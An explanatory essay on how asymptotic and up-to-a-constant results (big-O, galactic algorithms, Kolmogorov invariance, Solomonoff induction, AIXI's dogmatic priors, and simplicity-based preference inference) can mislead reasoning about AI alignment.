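# When results that hold in the limit or up to a constant mislead AI alignment reasoning

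## What does it mean for a result to hold in the limit or up to a constant?

Asymptotic analysis describes how one quantity behaves as another grows without bound, such as the running time of a program as its input gets longer, or the error of a learning system as it sees more data. Much of the theory of computing and machine learning consists of asymptotic results. Some hold in the limit, which means that a property becomes true, or as close to true as required, given enough time, data or computing power. Others hold up to a constant, which means that two quantities differ by at most a fixed amount, or a fixed factor, that does not grow with the size of the problem.

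AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, borrows a good deal from this theory. Researchers who disagree about whether a learning agent will eventually stop making dangerous mistakes, or about which goals training tends to produce, often rest their case on a theorem of one of these types. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a property holds once some resource is large enough. Such a proof can be correct without establishing the system's finite-time behaviour, which is what the system does with the data, time and compute it actually gets.

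### Big-O and the constants it leaves out

Let f(n) be the number of steps a program needs on an input of size n. Computer scientists rarely work out f(n) exactly. They compare it with a simpler formula g(n), such as n or n², using big-O notation. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* defines f(n) = O(g(n)) to mean that there is a constant C > 0 with f(n) ≤ C·g(n) for every n in some range, which usually starts at a "sufficiently large threshold" n₀. The claim that a program runs in O(n²) steps therefore leaves two numbers, C and n₀, unstated. The claim is true of a program that takes exactly n² steps and of one that takes 10⁵⁰·n² steps, because the notation puts no limit on the size of C. C is a hidden constant, a fixed number that a theorem leaves unstated because it does not grow with the quantity under study.

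Big-O gives an upper bound and Ω gives a lower one, so f(n) = Ω(g(n)) means that f is at least some constant multiple of g. When both bounds hold, f(n) = Θ(g(n)). The claim f(n) = o(g(n)) is stronger than f(n) = O(g(n)) and means that the ratio f(n)/g(n) shrinks to zero.

Dropping the constant is reasonable because it depends on the machine as much as the method. A computer twice as fast halves every running time, and a clumsy programming language may triple it, but neither changes how the time grows with the size of the input. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the convention to 1965, when the mathematician Jack Edmonds had found a clever way to pair up as many points of a network as possible. Listing every possible pairing would also have given the right answer, but in a time that grows exponentially. Edmonds used the word "good" to mark this difference, and asked for a bound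 on the running time that held at every input size. Later theorists, Richard Karp among them, took "good" to mean polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of n.

Edmonds worried that a rigid criterion might hold back useful methods, and Recht thinks polynomial time was always an imperfect definition of efficiency. His example is a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial. An exponential procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps takes fewer steps for every n from 2 up to about 13,700, and at the top of that range neither is practical to run.

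A constant can multiply a quantity or be added to it. If one method takes at most 1,000 times as many steps as another, that factor applies at every size. If it takes at most 1,000 more steps, the excess is trivial for a job of a billion steps but overwhelming for a job of ten. An additive constant is negligible only when the quantity it is added to is large, and even then it matters if that quantity appears in an exponent, since 2^(x+20) is about a million times 2^x. A 20-bit difference in length can therefore change a probability by a factor of about a million.

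### Limits and rates

A sequence of errors x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on tends to zero if, for every error level ε above zero, there is a time T after which all the errors stay below ε. The definition requires only that T exist, so T may be very large, and there may be no way to compute it.

The limit of a sequence doesn't constrain its first N terms, however large N is. Suppose a system makes one decision per step, and let x_t be 1 if decision t is a disaster and 0 if it is fine. If the first 10³⁰ decisions are all disasters and every later one is fine, the sequence still tends to zero, and so does its long-run average. At a billion decisions a second, the disasters continue for about 30 trillion years, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Someone who knows only the limit cannot distinguish this system from one that was perfect from the start.

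What separates them is the rate of convergence, which is how fast a quantity approaches its limit. Rates differ far more than people tend to expect. Here is how many steps three simple error formulas need before the error falls to a given level:

| Error after t steps | to reach 0.1 | to reach 0.01 | to reach 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/√t | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
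| 1/log₂ t | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |

All three tend to zero. With the logarithmic one, the error quickly falls to one in ten but, for practical purposes, never reaches one in a hundred.

Theorems vary in how much detail they give about rates and constants. The most useful kind gives an explicit formula with every constant filled in. A weaker kind gives only the shape of the bound, such as an error of O(1/√t), where t is the amount of data. The reader then knows that a hundred times more data cuts the bound by a factor of ten, but not how large the bound is to begin with. The weakest kind proves convergence without giving a rate. In some cases this is because nobody has worked the rate out, and more data or a better proof would settle it. But there may also be no rate to find, because the time needed depends on facts about the world that the theorem does not specify.

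### One time for each environment, or one time for all

That last case depends on the order of the phrases "for every" and "there is". If a lock's combination is a positive whole number k, and a learner tries 1, then 2, then 3, one number a day, the learner opens the lock on day k and can open it every day after that. So for every lock there is a day by which the learner succeeds, but there is no single day by which it succeeds on every lock, because on any day T the lock with combination T + 1 is still shut.

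Convergence is pointwise, or non-uniform, if for every environment and every error level there is a time T after which the error stays below that level, where T may depend on the environment. Uniform convergence is the stronger claim that for every error level, one T works for all environments in the class. People confuse the two because both can be loosely described as "the agent eventually performs well in any environment".

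Only the uniform version gives a date that someone can use to decide whether to switch a system on. The non-uniform version also implies that a date exists for the actual environment, but the date depends on which environment that is, and designers who knew that in detail would have little need for a learner. Restricting the class to finitely many locks makes convergence uniform, because the longest of the waiting times works for all of them. That wait can still be too long, since trying a million possible combinations at one a day takes about 2,700 years.

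### Crossover points and galactic algorithms

For an input of size n, a method that takes 1,000,000·n steps is asymptotically better than one that takes n² steps. At n = 1,000, however, the first method takes a billion steps and the second takes a million, so the first is a thousand times slower. The two are equal at n = 1,000,000. This is the crossover point, the size beyond which the asymptotic comparison correctly describes which method is faster. At n = 1,000,000,000, the first method is a thousand times faster.

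The crossover point grows very quickly as two growth rates get closer together. If we instead compare 1,000,000·n with n·log₂ n, the first method wins only when log₂ n exceeds a million. The smallest such n has about 300,000 digits, and no input will ever be that long.

Richard Lipton and Ken Regan call an algorithm "galactic" if its running time grows slowly with input size but it is of no use on any data that exists on Earth. The best-known example comes from multiplying whole numbers. The method children learn at school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps to O(n log n log log n) and conjectured that the best possible was n log n. Harvey and van der Hoeven published a method that reaches O(n log n) in 2021.

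Harvey and van der Hoeven's method shows where hidden constants come from. It cuts the two numbers into chunks and arranges them in a grid with d dimensions, which turns one large multiplication into many small ones on numbers of roughly n^(1/d) bits. It then repeats the process on the small multiplications. Each round takes at most K/d times as long as the one before, where K is a fixed number that the proof puts at 1,728. To keep the total within a constant multiple of n log n, each round has to take less time than the last, so d has to exceed 1,728, and they use d = 1,729. Each round may then take 1,728/1,729 as long as the previous one, so the bounds shrink slowly and can add up to about 1,729 times the time taken by the first round.

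The threshold is worse, because the proof applies the new procedure only to numbers of at least n₀ = 2^(1729¹²) bits and permits any convenient method below that, including the school method. Written out, n₀ has about 2 × 10³⁸ digits, and it is only the number of bits in the input. Harvey and van der Hoeven say they made no attempt to keep the constants small, and they list refinements that reduce K from 1,728 to 8. A dimension of 9 would then be enough. If the same formula for the threshold carried over, n₀ would shrink to a number with 85 billion digits, which is still far more bits than any real input has.

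Most experts believed that no method could multiply two n-bit integers in fewer than order n log n steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method, found by one of its models, that takes O(n(log n)^(1−ε)) steps. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) gives ε as 2⁻¹⁸², about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Ignoring constants, the new method is faster by a factor of (log n)^ε. For numbers with 10⁸⁰ bits, roughly one for each atom in the universe, that saves about one part in 10⁵⁴. The factor reaches 2 only when log₂ n reaches 2^(2¹⁸²).

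Volunteers then checked the algorithm in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step, and improved the bound in the process. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch puts the new ε at 2^(−14.38), or about 1 in 21,000. This is about 10⁵⁰ times larger than before, but on the same 10⁸⁰-bit numbers it saves less than 0.03 per cent.

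Harvey has little patience with people who laugh at the size of ε. He calls the gain "gobsmackingly enormous", and by the standards of his field it is. The previous big advance, by Martin Fürer in 2007, improved on Schönhage and Strassen by a factor smaller than log log n, and any positive power of log n eventually outgrows log log n. On our 10⁸⁰-bit numbers, though, log log n is about 8, while the new factor differs from 1 only in the fifty-fifth decimal place. Harvey is right about large enough n, but the people laughing are also right that the gain is negligible for any n that a real computer will ever handle.

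A second result from that autumn is even closer to the sequence with the arbitrary beginning. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that no method avoids exponential growth on this problem, and in late October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, that refutes it. The algorithm runs in subexponential time, meaning 2^(f(n)) steps where f(n)/n tends to zero. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version that attains the main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than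 39,000 digits. So f(n)/n stays at about 1 for every input that could fit in a computer's memory, and falls toward zero only past that threshold. OpenAI's paper does not state the threshold, so a reader has to derive it from the construction, as Szeider did.

Marcus Hutter's search algorithm, which is within a constant factor of the fastest provable method for any well-defined problem, has the same difficulty. So does the quantum attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published in November 2026.

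Better growth can still matter in practice. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices, which takes about n^2.81 steps where the obvious method takes n³, is in everyday use. Low-density parity-check codes, a scheme for correcting errors in transmitted data, took too much computation to decode when Robert Gallager devised them in 1960. Engineers largely ignored them for three decades, but hardware caught up and many applications now rely on them. A tiny theoretical improvement can also lead to a larger one. OpenAI's October release included a method for the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, which beat the classic n log n operation count with an ε of 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, judged it to be of "absolutely no practical value, for now" and wondered whether the gap would grow. It did within seven weeks. Maier (2026), in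 *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the follow-up of 24 November, which puts the minimum number of operations at about n times the square root of log n, in a model where each operation forms a weighted sum of two values. With a billion samples, log n is more than five times its square root, so the saving might matter to an engineer if the constant turns out to be tolerable.

Aaronson's view of the October results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) seems right. He expects nobody to deploy the new Fourier transform any time soon, but he expects mathematicians who come to understand the ideas to find practical uses for some of them. The results are valuable for their ideas and because they correct a false belief about what is possible. They don't help someone who has to run a program next week, and they may not help someone who has to decide next week whether an AI system is safe.

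### Terms for learning systems

In theorems about learning agents, a policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, given everything the agent has observed so far. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and the usual aim is a policy that makes the total reward large. The theory often gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number below 1, for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of one received now. A guarantee about the distant future can therefore concern rewards that barely affect the agent's discounted total.

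A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees any data. As observations come in, the learner raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted them well. Given enough data, the prior generally "washes out", provided that the true hypothesis had some probability to begin with. The lower that probability was, the more observations this takes. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis, a learner that starts from odds of one in a thousand needs about 10 observations to reach even odds, while one that starts from odds of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ needs 1,000.

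Many theoretical priors favour simple hypotheses, so they need a measure of simplicity. The standard measure uses a reference machine, which is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program once it is translated into the machine's language. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine. A string of a million zeros has a very short description because a few instructions can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Changing the reference machine changes description lengths by at most an additive constant. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of length L a weight of about 2^(−L), which puts that constant in an exponent.

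### Four ways for the argument to fail

An alignment argument of this kind applies a theorem to a system that people will train or use. That step can go wrong in four ways, and each would take different evidence to fix.

The constant may be huge. Suppose a proof shows that an agent takes at most C·√t harmful actions in its first t actions, and that C is a billion. Over the first million actions, the bound allows a trillion harmful ones, which is more than the agent takes in total. The bound is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to exclude anything, until the agent has taken more than 10¹⁸ actions. A sharper proof, or a direct calculation of C, could help.

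A result that holds in the limit may not give a rate of convergence. If a theorem proves that an agent eventually stops taking unsafe actions, but not when, then it is compatible with any finite record of behaviour. The agent could take a million unsafe actions in a row without refuting the theorem, and even a million safe actions would not show that the unsafe ones had ended. Confidence in the system has to come from another source, such as testing or knowledge of how it works inside.

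A system may also never reach the regime the theorem describes, even when the constant is modest and the rate is fully known. If the error is exactly 1/log₂ t, for example, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10³⁰ steps, far more than are available. Some theorems assume a learner that has found the best possible policy, or one that has tried every action in every situation infinitely often. No training run satisfies those conditions, and showing that the conclusion still holds when they are only roughly met requires a separate proof or experiment.

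Even a guarantee with small constants and a fast, explicit rate, applied to a system well inside the right regime, can leave room for serious harm. Suppose it bounds the average loss over a million decisions at one in ten thousand per decision, where 1 is the worst possible loss on a single decision. The system could still make a hundred decisions of the worst possible kind. The guarantee is excellent if the worst outcome is a badly worded email, but not if it is the release of a pathogen, since a single release may kill everyone.

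## Does the choice of reference machine matter if it only adds a constant?

The weight that a simplicity prior gives to a hypothesis depends on the reference machine. There are infinitely many universal computers to choose from, and a hypothesis that takes a thousand bits to describe on one may take ten on another. By the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the length of any hypothesis. This is the standard reason for not worrying about the choice of machine, and it is a good one for a system that only makes predictions. It is not enough for a system that also chooses actions, because those actions determine which evidence the system sees.

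### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal computers, and let K_U(s) be the description length of the string s on U. The theorem is that K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c for every s, where c depends on the two machines but not on s.

Müller (2010) gives a short proof in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Because U is universal, there is a string x such that when U reads x followed by any program p, it outputs whatever V would output on p. Such a string is a translator, and c is the length of the shortest one. The shortest program for s on V has K_V(s) bits. Putting the shortest translator in front of it gives a program of c + K_V(s) bits that prints s on U, so the shortest program for s on U is no longer than that. A translator in the other direction gives the matching bound for V.

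Nothing in the proof limits the size of c. In Müller's example, s is the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. A second machine, U_bad, prints s when its input is 0, and runs y on U_nice when its input is 1 followed by y. U_bad is universal, and it needs a translator of only one bit to imitate U_nice. For U_nice to imitate U_bad, the translator has to contain s, so it takes about a million bits. The theorem holds for this pair of machines, yet the description length of s is about a million bits on U_nice and one bit on U_bad.

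Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the effect of the constant depends on whether the machines or the string is fixed first. For two fixed machines, the difference between the description lengths they give a string, divided by the string's length, shrinks to zero as the string gets longer. If the string is fixed first, the difference can be made as large as you like by choosing different machines. Someone comparing a few particular hypotheses about an AI system is in the second situation, because the strings are already fixed. Delahaye and Zenil (2008) add in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that programming languages allow such a wide range of constants that the constant plays a major role in any practical attempt to measure a string's complexity.

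If a new machine shortens one hypothesis by 100 bits and doesn't change the length of its rival, their odds under a simplicity prior shift by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If it also lengthens the rival by 100 bits, the factor is 2²⁰⁰, the largest shift that 100-bit translators in both directions allow. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text, and an interpreter for one programming language written in another is usually much longer.

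### For prediction, the constant is a number of mistakes

Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit of a binary sequence. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the reference machine's output begins with that string when the machine is fed coin tosses as its program. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so strings with short programs get more probability. To predict the next digit, the method compares the probability of the data followed by 1 with that of the data followed by 0.

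The same predictor can also be written as a mixture, which is a weighted average over all the computable processes that might be generating the data. A process μ gets a weight w(μ) of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its description length. If ξ(x) is the probability that the mixture gives to the data x, then ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x), since the right-hand side is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

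−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ), approximately.

The left-hand side is the mixture's total loss, where a prediction that gave probability q to what happened has a loss of −log₂ q bits. So the mixture's total loss exceeds μ's by at most about K(μ) bits, on any data and for a sequence of any length.

If μ is the true source of the data, this also bounds the error in the predicted probabilities. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, traces this result to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next digit is 1. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates squared error to logarithmic loss, the expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence is at most about 0.35·K(μ).

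For a deterministic sequence, the bound on the predictor's loss also limits its mistakes, where a mistake means giving the correct digit a probability of one half or less. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the loss, and the total loss is at most about K(μ) bits, so the predictor makes at most about K(μ) mistakes over the whole sequence. Switching to a machine with a 100-bit translator raises that limit by at most about 100. The factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in the prior odds becomes only 100 mistakes because the loss depends on the logarithm of the prior.

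This is a strong guarantee for an asymptotic result, and better than bare convergence, because it limits the total error to an explicit number. But it doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that on a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits, the bound allows the predictor to get all of its first m predictions wrong. That hardly matters if wrong predictions do little harm and the sequence is long.

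### An agent that never tests its own assumptions

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to agents that act, and called the result AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI's prior is a mixture over all computable environments, and it picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward under that mixture. No real computer can run AIXI, but many researchers treated it as the ideal that a real agent should approximate.

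AIXI inherits a form of Solomonoff's guarantee, in that it learns to predict the rewards that follow from its own policy. But it need not learn what would have followed from actions it doesn't take, just as a diner who always orders the soup never finds out about the fish. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the outcome whatever it predicts.

Leike and Hutter turn this gap into a theorem. They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays zero reward for ever, a condition they call hell. The new prior is

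ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

Every computable environment still has positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows π, the environments ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Deviating from π earns nothing from then on if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, where 1 means receiving the maximum reward at every step. The expected value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under both hypotheses, and if that value is above ε, following π is the only optimal choice at every step. The agent then never deviates, so it never makes the one observation that could refute ν.

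With ε = 0.01, an expected reward of 2 per cent of the maximum is enough to keep the agent following π. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted digit, with a policy π that gets one digit in three right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets one in three, though it would do better by tossing a coin. It deviates from π only if its expected reward under π falls below ε, or if it cares only about the next reward, because then hell doesn't deter it.

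When ε is 0.01, ξ has a weight of 0.005 inside ξ′. If ξ′ were used only for prediction, its total log loss over the whole future would therefore exceed that of ξ by at most a constant log₂ 200 bits, which is less than 8. Yet the same change of prior can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it might have earned.

The proof uses the fact that ξ is itself one of the environments in the mixture, but the result doesn't depend on this. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the argument to classes that don't contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a second one that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and it gives the second environment far more weight than the first.

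### Optimality that depends on the machine

Leike and Hutter re-examined several optimality theorems proved for AIXI before 2015, including one showing that it is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Every policy meets this condition, including AIXI. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse than π there, so π is still Pareto optimal. Even a policy of always pressing the same button is Pareto optimal, so the theorem about AIXI is vacuous.

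Another theorem is about Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. If the machines differ, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

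The choice of reference machine can also skew the measure. For an AIXI defined with any given machine, another machine can assign weight 1 − ε to an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Measured with this second machine, AIXI scores at most ε, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which means that calling it the most intelligent agent is meaningless unless the machine is specified.

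All these constructions need a perverse machine, but choosing a sensible one would not completely repair the theory. AIXI's supporters had conjectured that it would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can fall short of this, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to every prior that stays fixed from the start. AIXI can fail because it eventually stops exploring. It leaves an action untried if it expects to lose more reward by trying it than it would gain from the information, and in some environments that action is the better one. Leike and Hutter trace this to discounting, since an agent that values early rewards more has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much.

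Orseau's result is much milder than theirs. An agent that misses the best available action in some environments may still do well, while one with a dogmatic prior can do almost arbitrarily badly. A Bayesian agent also approaches optimal behaviour in some environments, notably those where it can always get from any state to any other, if its horizon keeps growing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives extra exploration as the remedy in other environments, though exploring can itself be dangerous.

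### Can a learning phase wash out a bad prior?

Perhaps the agent's operators can test its assumptions if the agent won't. A commenter on the online forum *LessWrong* proposed this under *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a post about the Leike and Hutter result. The agent would begin with a phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides its controls and makes it try many different actions. The commenter argued that all universal priors should converge if this phase is long enough.

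This works against the dogmatic prior in the exact form Leike and Hutter gave it. When the operator forces one deviation, the agent receives a positive reward. Because ν gave that outcome probability zero, it is ruled out. But a small change to ν defeats the remedy. Suppose hell follows only from deviations after day 1,000, and the learning phase ends on day 1,000. The altered ν then predicts everything in the learning phase as well as the true environment does, so the odds between them don't change.

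Another commenter made a similar objection with a promise instead of a threat. A prior could put a large weight on a world that looks just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. Forced exploration changes the relative odds of two hypotheses only if they predict different results during the exploration, and no training phase could include blowing up the sun.

The same commenter argued that a learning phase helps only with some priors. An agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to, and a bad enough prior would still be bad after forced exploration. That leaves priors that reliably become good after a known amount of exploration, and nobody had yet described one. The commenter who proposed the learning phase had already granted that a ridiculous prior would take ridiculously long to correct. The proposal therefore seems to need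 some restriction on the prior, which is what it was meant to avoid.

Others in the thread hoped to set a minimum rate of exploration instead. But suppose two theories of physics both fit all the data so far, and an experiment that would tell them apart would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. The agent needs a prior to judge how probable the first theory is, and therefore whether to run the experiment.

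In a later version of the idea, the agent does not explore at all, and a person or some other trusted party explores for it. A coauthor of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* recommended this in a forum discussion of the paper. He also observed that almost every policy is optimal for a Bayesian agent with some universal prior, so we can say little in general about how much such an agent will explore or learn. A human guide can supply evidence the agent would never have gathered alone, but how much the agent trusts that evidence still depends on its prior.

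### The search for a natural machine

A direct solution would be to find the right machine, which Müller tried to do with a random walk. He reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, as U_bad is for U_nice. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits as input. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that machine. If natural machines are easy to imitate, the walk should keep returning to them, and the share of time it spends at each machine would be a neutral measure of how natural that machine is.

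Müller proved that no such measure exists on the set of all universal machines. He built an infinite chain of them, in which machine number i turns into the next one with probability 1 − 2^(−i) as it reads i random bits. A random walk that starts on the chain has at least a 29 per cent chance of following it forever. The fraction of time the walk spends at any particular machine tends to zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a well-behaved measure, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that any other method would also require such a choice. To describe the state of a box of gas as a string, someone has to decide how to encode it, and two encodings differ by a computable reshuffling of the strings. Applying that reshuffling to the output of every machine in a well-behaved set gives another well-behaved set, and there is no more reason to call one natural than the other. Delahaye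 and Zenil had hoped to infer naturalness from models of computation whose output distributions converge, but the answer still depends on the set of models.

Müller's argument rules out a uniquely correct machine, but it doesn't show that all machines are equally reasonable. Müller himself considers 2^(−1,000,000) a better probability than one half for his string of coin tosses. For safety, it might be enough to avoid the perverse machines. Several people in the *LessWrong* thread suspected that an ordinary programming language would be good enough, though they admitted they were relying on instinct and had no proof.

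The instinct has some merit. In an ordinary language, the obvious program for a dogmatic environment contains the program for the plain environment plus a description of π and the rule about hell. If these additions take 200 bits, the dogmatic environment starts with about 2⁻²⁰⁰ times the weight of the plain one, far too little to deter the agent from anything worth doing. But this estimate covers only the dogmas that somebody has thought to write down, and shorter programs may have the same effect.

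Requiring the chosen machine to have a short translator to and from a familiar one is not enough either. Leike and Hutter calculate that the extra length needed to make a familiar machine imitate a dogmatic one depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the familiar machine, the policy π and the threshold ε. "Do nothing" is about as short as a policy can be, so a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing may need only a short translator to and from a sensible one. Leike and Hutter also point out that the requirement just moves the problem to the choice of the familiar machine.

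### Is the prior objective?

In the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe it as an "objective and absolute" definition of simplicity. Sterkenburg disputes this in a 2016 paper, using a theorem of Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter. The theorem shows that the predictors Solomonoff's definition yields as the machine varies are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over the same class of hypotheses whose priors a computer can approximate from below. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing a prior, with all the freedom that involves. Solomonoff had long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw, but in his later work he accepted it as a way to include prior knowledge.

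Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds that simplicity does not explain why the predictor works. The proof of the error bound needs only the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x), which holds for any prior that gives μ positive weight, whether or not it favours short programs. I think this is right, so the bound is not evidence that simple hypotheses tend to be true.

Defenders of objectivity can still argue that predictors built on different machines almost surely come to agree as the data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts this for the sake of argument but notes that it doesn't guarantee agreement in the short run. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, a row of zeros that switches to ones is simpler than a row of zeros that continues, so the predictor may predict a one after a long row of zeros.

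Neth's main objection is that the convergence holds for predictors that nobody can run. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and its defenders usually answer that computers can approximate it. But for any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence that it predicts badly. The sequence starts with 0, and each later digit is whichever one the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if it gives both the same probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and after the first digit, the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half.

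Two approximations may therefore each give zero probability to a sequence that the other allows. Neth then uses Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's result that if one predictor allows for something the other rules out, it must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data. The difference between using a natural and a gruesome machine might then never disappear, however much data comes in.

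A system that people can build keeps one part of Solomonoff's guarantee. The inequality behind the bound holds for any list of predictors, including a short one. If engineers average a million computable predictors with equal weights, the average never falls more than 20 bits behind the best of them, however long it runs. This small, explicit bound doesn't depend on a reference machine. But somebody has to choose the predictors, and if none of them is good, the average may not be good either.

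## Can simplicity arguments tell us what goals a trained system has?

Two AI systems can behave identically in training yet have different goals. Researchers often appeal to simplicity to predict which goal training is likely to produce. They argue that training favours simple solutions, so the goal with the shorter description is the more likely result.

When a system predicts a sequence, the data eventually outweigh a poor choice of reference machine. But if two hypotheses predict the same data, the data can't change their relative odds, so any effect the choice of machine has on those odds is permanent.

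### Working out what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most assume that people act optimally apart from random errors, but people also have systematic biases. So in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a program could infer the reward function and the biases together.

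Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, so further observation can't help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with π, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns π. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown that whatever an assistant does, if it knows nothing more, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

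Armstrong and Mindermann show that a simplicity prior, the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, does not rule out three absurd pairs of planner and reward function R. In the first, the person wants nothing and the planner returns π regardless. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do, so R is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst action according to their own reward function.

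The proof that these pairs are simple starts with the simplest compatible pair (p, R). One short program applies p to R, which gives π, and another turns π into one of the absurd pairs. If the two programs together add at most c bits, the absurd pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if it can do all these conversions in c bits. In an ordinary language, the conversions need little more than a loop that searches for the largest value. Reversing both parts of a pair is just as easy, so a pair containing a person's true reward function is nearly the same length as one containing its exact opposite. Measures of complexity that include running time give the same results.

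The constant c limits what this proves. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could make the true pair the shortest, but the constant can weaken the argument even without one. An absurd pair within c bits of the simplest pair has at least 2^(−c) times its weight, but that lower bound is only about 10⁻³⁰ if c is 100. The theorem is therefore consistent with the true pair being the simplest and by far the most probable, in which case the simplicity prior works perfectly. The prior fails only if the true pair is longer than an absurd one, and the theorem guarantees this only when the true pair is more than c bits longer than the shortest pair.

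Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is not close to the minimum, and they have good informal evidence. A full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In the anchoring effect, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of the detail isn't in π, since people from different cultures disagree about whether a given action was rational, and even one person's judgement can change over time. If these judgements take a few thousand bits, they take far more than a loop and a comparison, so the conjecture is plausible for ordinary languages.

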